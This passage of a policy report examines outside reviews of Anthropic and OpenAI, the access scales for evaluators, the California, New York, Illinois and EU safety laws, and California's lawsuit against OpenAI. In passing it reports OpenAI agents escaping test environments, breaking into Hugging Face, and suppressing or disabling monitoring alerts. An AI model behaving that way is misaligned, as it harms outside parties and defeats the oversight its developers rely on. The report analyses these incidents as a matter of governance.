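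METR worked on the review from 12 August to 29 October. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR had data on training and computing power, test results from unreleased models, and interviews with staff. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. It was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the increase. It attributed roughly 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI in research, but considered that figure very uncertain.

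Only someone with inside access could have made this estimate. Anthropic's published figure was 1.7 times, and METR's was higher because it included models that Anthropic had not released. METR could also assess informal polls in which employees said the latest internal model made them up to 12 times faster. It treated these polls as very weak evidence. If AI made half of a project 12 times faster but did not speed up the other half, such as waiting for a training run to finish, the whole project would be only about 1.8 times faster.

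Anthropic then removed most of the evidence that METR had found most useful. METR acknowledged that the report was not transparent about its evidence and that the public would have to trust METR's judgment more than it should. In a statement quoted by ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), McCandlish accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. He defended them, saying the details were commercially sensitive and might help other developers go faster, which would increase the risk METR was worried about.

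That is a reasonable argument for withholding a description of how to speed up research. But the same redactions protected Anthropic's lead over its competitors shortly before a planned stock market listing, and readers can't tell which purpose a given deletion served. One remedy would be to let a second evaluator, bound by the same confidentiality, read the full report and publish only whether it agreed. This would be equivalent to the repeat measurements in Gujarat.

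Zvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* quotes METR's Ajeya Cotra, who thought from reading the report and Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy that the company had already crossed the policy's threshold for a dramatic acceleration. McCandlish promised that Anthropic would publish its own analysis, including where it stood against the policy. An outside reviewer could therefore say publicly that Anthropic appeared to have crossed a threshold, but Anthropic would give the official answer.

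### OpenAI's four projects

OpenAI announced its embedded assessors on 16 November. It signed agreements with four organisations, each with its own project.

| Assessor | What it examines | What it may publish |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could covertly work against their developer, and whether safeguards would notice | Two reports, after OpenAI redacts confidential information |
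| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Its findings, after redaction |
| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests after training | Its findings, but no results on models that only OpenAI uses |
| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | What it learns as the work progresses, though it reports mainly to OpenAI's own researchers |

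Apollo will examine whether models have tried to subvert safeguards during internal use. The public otherwise knows only what OpenAI chooses to disclose about this. METR can set its own priorities within the training run it has agreed to study. According to ITPro, OpenAI said the work also supported its promise under the White House Accord to arrange independent assessments of its controls.

Apollo has published the most detailed terms, which Zvi quotes at length in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. A team of six will work inside OpenAI for four months. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence for its conclusions, but may not ask for a removal merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may explain how a redaction affects its conclusions.

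Apollo cannot publish what it learns in conversation with employees unless it establishes the point independently or OpenAI formally confirms it. If an engineer mentioned that a team had skipped a safety test, for example, Apollo would need the test records or a statement from OpenAI. If OpenAI refused to make one, Apollo could report the refusal and explain how it limited the conclusions. Readers might then suspect a problem without learning what it was. The rule protects OpenAI from rumours, but it can also keep true accusations out of print, especially those with no written record.

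### Whether OpenAI kept its promise

Critics compared these terms with Altman's promise of employee-like access. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told Boise State Public Radio in *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* that only two of the assessors seemed free to speak to employees. None could read internal messages on Slack, where staff discuss their work. Apollo can have substantive conversations only with employees OpenAI has approved. If anyone else approaches its team, Apollo has to involve OpenAI first.

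Approved interviewees may be honest, but they can only describe what they know. If OpenAI approves the engineers who built a monitoring system, Apollo will learn how the system is supposed to work but may not meet the researcher who accidentally found a way around it. After the October dismissals, an employee would also need some courage to ask for a conversation that OpenAI will hear about.

OpenAI can withhold information for reasons of security, technical difficulty or intellectual property, according to Mother Jones. The magazine also found a footnote in which OpenAI conceded that METR's project was narrower than the alignment assessment METR had proposed in October. METR had wanted to survey misalignment broadly, ideally with the same access to code and infrastructure as an employee studying similar questions.

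OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for embedded assessments and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. Assessors can ask to speak to employees OpenAI has not approved. Lama Ahmad, who leads this work at OpenAI, said the company was giving deep access to some of the most sensitive tools and models its researchers use. Korbak, one of the dismissed employees, called Altman's phrase "an awkward overpromise that the company wants to quietly walk back".

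On the published terms, the critics are right that OpenAI fell short of its promise. Reviewers could speak only to approved staff and did not see the company's messages, so they had less access than an employee usually has. OpenAI still gave more than the law required. The policy advocate Nathan Calvin considered the projects a reasonable first step, and Zvi welcomed them while arguing that they fell well short of the pledge.

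Zvi also objected to the scope of the four projects, since none of them covers whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments. Assessors could report favourably on all four subjects even if OpenAI had released a model that breached its Preparedness Framework. By contrast, Anthropic's terms with METR explicitly cover its safety practices, although METR had not yet published a report under them.

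The choice of reviewers raises a different problem in each programme. METR is respected and takes no fee, but both companies rely on it heavily and so share its blind spots. Goodfire's position is more awkward because much of its work will help OpenAI debug its models. Zvi cites a report in The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined. The refusal is a good sign of Goodfire's independence, but the episode also shows how closely a reviewer's commercial interests can be tied to the company it examines.

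### Levels of access

Companies use phrases such as "deep access" and "employee-like access" without defining them. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) proposed a clearer scale. It separated access to the model, information about it and the time available, then combined these into three access levels (ALs).

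| | AL1 | AL2 | AL3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Query it, read its reasoning and test versions without safety training | Also fine-tune it and see the probabilities behind its word choices | Also read and alter its internal activity |
| Information | Basic facts about training data and internal tests; details of safeguards | Also test methods and non-public settings | Also full internal test reports and a detailed breakdown of training data |
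| Time | At least 20 business days | At least 20 business days | More than 20 business days |

They linked the levels to the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which calls for "appropriate" access without defining the term. In their reading, AL1 is the minimum under the code, AL2 matches the best access companies had already given, and AL3 goes further. They thought frontier companies could provide AL2 without significant security risks.

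Time matters because serious failures may be rare. If a model misbehaves in one run out of 1,000, a reviewer with time for 500 runs has a 39% chance of seeing it at least once. With 5,000 runs, the chance is over 99%. Deeper access can partly make up for limited time, for example by letting a reviewer measure the probability of a response directly instead of sampling thousands of answers. Charnock and colleagues found that outside testers of Claude Sonnet 4.5 had about a week or less for testing.

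Measured this way, both embedded programmes are well ahead of what was normal in January 2026, though neither fits a single level:

- METR at Anthropic is probably near AL3 for information, since its access resembles that of the company's own risk teams. Its access to the model is harder to place. Charnock and colleagues note that even the word probabilities provided at AL2 can reveal parts of a model's architecture, which Anthropic keeps off limits.
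- Apollo at OpenAI has far more time than AL3 requires, and its access to training data, evaluation results and records of interventions places it at AL2 or above for information. Its announced access to models and checkpoints guarantees only AL1.
- Transluce has six weeks, or 30 business days, with selected models and supporting data. This meets AL3 for time but perhaps only AL1 for the model.
- Goodfire's study of model internals suggests AL3 for the model, but its terms are the vaguest of the four.

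The time given to the Hugging Face investigators would have fallen below AL1, even though they read transcripts that no ordinary model test would provide. Charnock and colleagues designed the scale for testing dangerous capabilities, and it doesn't measure whether a reviewer can interview staff in private, read internal messages or publish without approval. A company could therefore offer AL3 access and still keep the reviewer from investigating who ignored a warning.

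### First results, and the other developers

By early December 2026, neither METR at Anthropic nor any of OpenAI's four assessors appears to have published a report under the new embedded terms. The closest to a first result is the summary of the summer's work on OpenAI's monitoring system, which METR and Redwood described as a pilot for embedded evaluations. Apollo's four-month project runs into 2027, and OpenAI and Transluce intend to begin a second, broader assessment early that year. That assessment would include information on how test results affect decisions to release a model, which none of the first four projects covers.

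Google, Meta and xAI do not appear to have announced embedded assessors. Google and Meta gave METR non-public information for the Frontier Risk Report. xAI has provided METR with access and tokens but was not one of the four companies that took part in the report. All three signed the White House Accord and agreed to hire an external auditor by the end of December. They could meet that commitment without giving the auditor an office, any interviews with engineers or the right to publish findings.

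## Whether legal duties widen what developers cover

Developers agreed to all of those reviews voluntarily, but several new laws impose duties on them. Some require a developer to publish its own safety framework and follow it. Others provide for outside audits of what the developer wrote. The European Union also lists risks that a framework must cover, which gives the developer less choice over its scope.

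### Publishing a framework and following it

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, took effect in January 2026. Most of its duties fall on large frontier developers, meaning companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue that have used more than 10^26 computing operations to train a model. Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12* reproduces the central section. A large developer must write, publish and comply with a framework that describes its approach to ten subjects, including:

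- thresholds for deciding whether a model could pose a catastrophic risk
- safeguards, and a review of them before release or extensive internal use
- assessments by third parties
- security for the weights of unreleased models
- risks from the company's own use of its models, including models that get round oversight

Many voluntary promises left out the last item. But the developer only has to describe how it approaches each subject, and it still picks the thresholds, tests and safeguards. A company that wrote "we use third parties where appropriate" could argue that it had dealt with outside assessment. In the findings quoted in ETO AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), the legislature declared that it wanted more transparency and that safety would depend partly on developers taking due care, and it did not claim to be doing more.

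The definition of catastrophic risk also limits what the law covers. According to Skadden's *Landmark California AI Safety Legislation May Serve as a Model* (2025), the harm must exceed 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage, and the model must have given expert-level help with a biological, chemical, radiological or nuclear weapon, evaded control, or carried out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight. A cyberattack in which a criminal closely directed the model through each step would therefore seem to fall outside the cyberattack clause. Developers' own frameworks usually cover that case, so the law covers less here than companies had already promised to.

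A developer can change its framework at any time but must publish any material change, with a justification, within 30 days. Read literally, this would let a company weaken a safeguard, release a model under the new text and tell the public four weeks later. The law prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or compliance with the framework, unless the company made them reasonably and in good faith. Developers may redact trade secrets and sensitive security details, but they must describe and justify each redaction as far as those concerns allow, and keep the unredacted version for five years.

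The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation. The law firm O'Melveny says these penalties apply to large frontier developers, although smaller ones must also publish a transparency report when they release a new model. The fine is small for a large developer. If a model earned $10 million a day, delaying it for a week to finish a promised test would cost $70 million in sales, compared with a maximum fine of $1 million for one violation. A long breach might count as several violations, but Stelling and colleagues point out that it is legally unclear what counts as a violation.

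New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, follows much the same design. Developers will have 72 hours to report a safety incident, compared with 15 days for most incidents in California, and fines rise to $3 million for repeat violations. The bill the legislature passed in June 2025 was stricter and would have barred the release of a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul then negotiated changes that brought it closer to SB 53.

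*Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the conservative American Enterprise Institute, argues that mandatory transparency is the right starting point because the technology changes faster than detailed rules can follow. The Carnegie Endowment also sees SB 53 as a first step, one whose value depends on choices California has yet to make, such as how detailed a framework must be.

### The first alleged breach

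Within weeks of SB 53 taking effect, OpenAI and a watchdog group, The Midas Project, disagreed over the wording of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. In early February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model that it treated as High cybersecurity risk under the framework. The Midas Project alleged that the framework required safeguards at that risk level against the model deceiving or sabotaging the company, and that OpenAI had not put them in place. OpenAI replied that it needed them only if a model also had long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for extended periods (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*).

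| Hacking ability | Long-range autonomy | Safeguards required, as Midas reads it | Safeguards required, as OpenAI reads it |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| High | No | Yes | No |
| Below High | Yes or no | No | No |

The two sides differ only on the middle row, where OpenAI placed its model. The company said tests and its own experts had found no long-range autonomy, but it conceded that it has no definitive way to measure this ability and relies on substitutes. On OpenAI's reading, the duty therefore depends on a judgment that outsiders can hardly check.

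OpenAI called the framework's wording "ambiguous" and said it had clarified its intention in the safety report published with the model. That is a weak answer, because a company that notices an ambiguity before a release can amend its framework first. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the advocacy group Encode, did not think the text was ambiguous. The attorney general's office would neither confirm nor deny an investigation, and no penalty appears to have followed.

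Tyler Johnston, who founded the Midas Project, said the alleged breach was especially embarrassing because SB 53 requires so little. A company can choose its own plan and revise it, as long as it follows the plan and is honest about it. But the case shows that critics can now allege a breach of the law when a company misreads its own framework in its own favour. Before 2026, the company risked only bad publicity.

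### An incident below the reporting threshold

SB 53 also requires developers to report critical safety incidents to the state. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, but the state said the attack did not meet the law's reporting threshold (Pho, 2026, *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*). The law defines critical safety incidents mainly by death, injury or catastrophic risk, and the break-in physically hurt nobody.

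State senator Scott Wiener had proposed a broader bill, SB 1047, which Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024. It would have required developers to be able to shut their models down and, from 2026, to undergo annual outside audits. Wiener thinks choosing the narrower law was a mistake. Nobody can know whether SB 1047 would have prevented the attack, but it would have given an auditor a reason to visit the developer beforehand.

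The high threshold also undermines the main argument for SB 53, which is that compulsory disclosure gives legislators evidence for later rules. Legislators would want to study warnings such as an agent that escapes but does little damage, and such escapes are far more common than disasters. If developers report only catastrophes, the state learns of the problem too late. The Carnegie Endowment therefore recommends ensuring that the government receives enough information about serious incidents.

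### Laws that bring in auditors

Illinois' SB 315 resembles the laws in California and New York but adds annual independent audits from 2028. Auditors could catch a company ignoring its own framework, which the public or a regulator could not easily do by reading the document. An audit would reveal much less if the framework were full of phrases such as "may consider".

California has passed two laws about those who assess and audit AI. Random Length News describes SB 813 as a framework for independent verification organisations, which can assess AI models for safety and risk. AB 1405 creates a state register of AI auditors who check compliance with state law, and sets standards for their independence, transparency and integrity. In September 2026 Governor Newsom ordered state agencies to put both laws into effect faster.

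The two laws could fill a gap in the White House Accord, which has no independence standard for auditors. But they do not seem to require developers to use an independent auditor, since California's November recommendations still included a proposal to make independent testing compulsory. Under SB 813, verification organisations could judge whether a model is safe as well as whether its developer followed its own plan. This is a wider examination than an audit of the company's text, but a developer with a weak framework would have little reason to volunteer for it.

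The trial in Gujarat suggests that the effect of compulsory audits in Illinois will depend heavily on who chooses and pays the auditors. The audits will also be limited to the scope the developer has chosen, unless the law sets another standard to measure the developer against.

### Europe's list of risks

The EU's AI Act places duties on providers of general-purpose AI models with "systemic risk", a category that includes the most capable models. A company can show compliance by signing a code of practice published in July 2025. As Stelling and colleagues explain, signatories must give the EU's AI Office a framework that meets the code's criteria for managing risk.

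The code's safety and security chapter names four risks that every signatory has to assess:

- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons
- loss of control
- cyberattacks
- harmful manipulation

Signatories must also look for other systemic risks that their models might create. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the whole code. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta refused to sign. A company that refuses is still bound by the AI Act and has to show in some other way that it meets its legal duties.

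Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce these duties. It can demand documents, evaluate a model itself or through independent experts, and require a company to reduce a risk. It can also restrict a model or have it withdrawn from the European market. Fines can reach 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million, which is hundreds of times the maximum for a single violation in California.

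Even so, signatories decide most of the details themselves. They choose the tests, set the boundaries between risk levels, and judge which safeguards are enough. The Commission can question those choices, but it has had its powers for only a few months.

| Law | What it adds to a self-written commitment | What the developer still decides |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53 (California) | Ten subjects, publication and a duty to comply | Thresholds, tests, safeguards and when to change them |
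| RAISE Act (New York), from January 2027 | Much the same, with faster incident reports | Much the same |
| SB 315 (Illinois), audits from 2028 | An annual independent audit | Much of what the auditor has to check |
| SB 813 and AB 1405 (California) | Verification organisations and standards for auditors | Apparently, whether to use them |
| AI Act and code of practice (EU) | Four named risks, with a regulator that can test models and restrict them | Tests, risk levels and safeguards, subject to challenge |

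### Manipulation as a test case

Manipulation is an unusually clear test of whether a legal list changes what a company covers, because the European code lists it and California's definition of catastrophic risk does not. The code describes the risk as strategically distorting the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or important decision-makers through persuasion, deception or personal targeting.

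OpenAI dropped persuasion from its Preparedness Framework three months before Europe's code appeared. It then signed the code, and the governance framework it wrote in May 2026 to comply with the law covers manipulation again. California did not require the category, so the code is the most likely reason it returned. Google DeepMind added a threshold for manipulation in September 2025, two months after the code was published. The timing is consistent with the code's influence, although Google may have planned the change anyway.

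The law seems to have changed OpenAI's list of risks more than its decisions, since manipulation is the only one of the four risks named in the code for which the governance framework has no capability tiers. The code appears to require measurable tiers for all four and to allow other criteria only for risks it doesn't name. If the Commission reads it that way, OpenAI will have to set a tier for manipulation or explain why it can't.

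OpenAI's preference for monitoring after release has some merit. Suppose a model persuades 5% of the people who discuss an election with it to switch from one of two candidates to the other. If a tenth of voters discuss the election with it, 0.5% of all voters switch, and the gap between the candidates moves by one percentage point. A test before release can estimate the 5%, but only monitoring can show how many voters are using the model this way. The test would still be useful, because if a new version scored 20%, the company would have good reason to delay its release.

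Legal duties seem to have led developers to cover manipulation as a risk, though most of the evidence comes from one company. Laws have also brought internal use of models and smaller disasters into some developers' documents. So far, no developer is publicly known to have withheld a model because one of these laws required it.

A fuller test would repeat Stelling and colleagues' scoring of 12 safety frameworks, which was done before SB 53 took effect. Most companies scored near zero on promising to look for previously unknown risks, and the median score for having a dedicated executive risk officer was zero. The European code asks signatories to look for risks beyond the four it names. If scores for unknown risks rose among signatories but not at Meta, that would be fair evidence that the code had widened what companies cover.

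### California's lawsuit against OpenAI

On 16 November 2026 California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in San Francisco over the Hugging Face attack and related incidents. Reuters described the case as the first by a state over the cyberattacks. No court has ruled on the allegations.

The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites two laws on its first page, both much older than SB 53. The Unfair Competition Law prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and the state's public nuisance law allows a court to order an end to activity that harms a community or a considerable number of people.

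The first claim centers on OpenAI's public statements. The state alleges that OpenAI assured people that it ran risky tests under strict control and constant oversight, in secure environments that models could not escape. But according to the complaint, OpenAI removed protections during training, missed or ignored signs that agents had escaped in the weeks before the attack, and learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it. The state also alleges that OpenAI broke its own internal policies.

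California's law may make it easier for the state to take action over developers' promises about unreleased models. The state generally has to show that the public was likely to be deceived, and it does not have to find a customer who relied on the statement.

The nuisance claim does not depend on a promise, so a company that had never said anything about safety could face it too. According to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*, the state asks the court to weigh the potential harm to businesses, public institutions and internet users against the social value of unsafe testing.

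Bonta wants the court to order safer testing and development. The state also seeks the return of money or property gained through unfair competition, the surrender of profits from the alleged misconduct, and $2,500 from each defendant for each violation. The two named defendants are OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC, so 200 violations would cost them a combined $1 million, the same as the maximum SB 53 fine for a single violation. The total would depend on how the court counted violations.

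The complaint also cites OpenAI's admission to the attorney general's office that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. IBTimes UK cautions that these are self-reported cases, not confirmed cyberattacks. Bonta's office says the full extent is unknown because OpenAI has not answered its detailed questions, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public*.

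OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, replied that the lawsuit appeared to single the company out over a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified. He pointed to the technical and independent reports published since July, stronger safeguards and the new rules for disclosing misalignment, and said OpenAI would keep working with the attorney general (Associated Press, *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack*, 2026). His reply describes what OpenAI changed after the attack but doesn't answer the allegation that earlier assurances were misleading.

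An official confirmed on 30 September 2026 that the Federal Trade Commission had also opened an inquiry into Anthropic, OpenAI and other laboratories. The agency has announced no findings, but it can act against deceptive claims, which makes it a second body that could hold companies to their public statements.

### Whether liability encourages vaguer promises

A lawyer reading the complaint might advise an AI company to promise less, because the state based part of its case on confident statements about secure test environments. Associated Press reports that Bonta also cited OpenAI's own disclosure in October that agents used inside the company could suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring. If honest reports are regularly used as evidence, companies may write fewer of them.

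The fines under SB 53, the law written specifically for frontier AI, are probably too small to make developers much more cautious. If a precise promise carries a 5% chance each year of a $1 million penalty, its expected cost is $50,000 a year, which is trivial for a large developer. A court order to surrender profits or change how the company tests its models would matter far more. The lawsuit is therefore a stronger reason for caution than SB 53.

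Vague wording was common before companies faced any of these penalties, and Stelling and colleagues found it throughout the frameworks they scored. OpenAI's defence in the GPT-5.3-Codex dispute shows how ambiguity can help an accused company, but the disputed text dates from 2025, so SB 53 cannot have caused it. Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause in February 2026, less than two months after California gained the power to fine companies for breaking their frameworks. The timing is consistent with fear of liability, though Anthropic gave other reasons and had been adding exceptions since 2024.

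A company could also limit its liability by keeping two documents, as OpenAI does with its governance framework and its Preparedness Framework. No court has decided which document counts as OpenAI's framework under SB 53. If only the governance framework does, OpenAI could break a stricter promise in the Preparedness Framework without breaching its duty to comply, though it would still have to avoid misleading statements about either document.

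Legislators can weaken the incentive to be vague by making some details compulsory. A law could require each framework to state how many days of outside testing a model receives, or what share of attempts to get round its safeguards may succeed. A developer could still choose a low standard, but customers could compare it with competitors' standards, and an auditor could check whether the developer met it. Liability for conduct has a similar effect. If California wins its nuisance claim, a developer that promises nothing will still be liable for unsafe tests, so staying silent will protect it much less.
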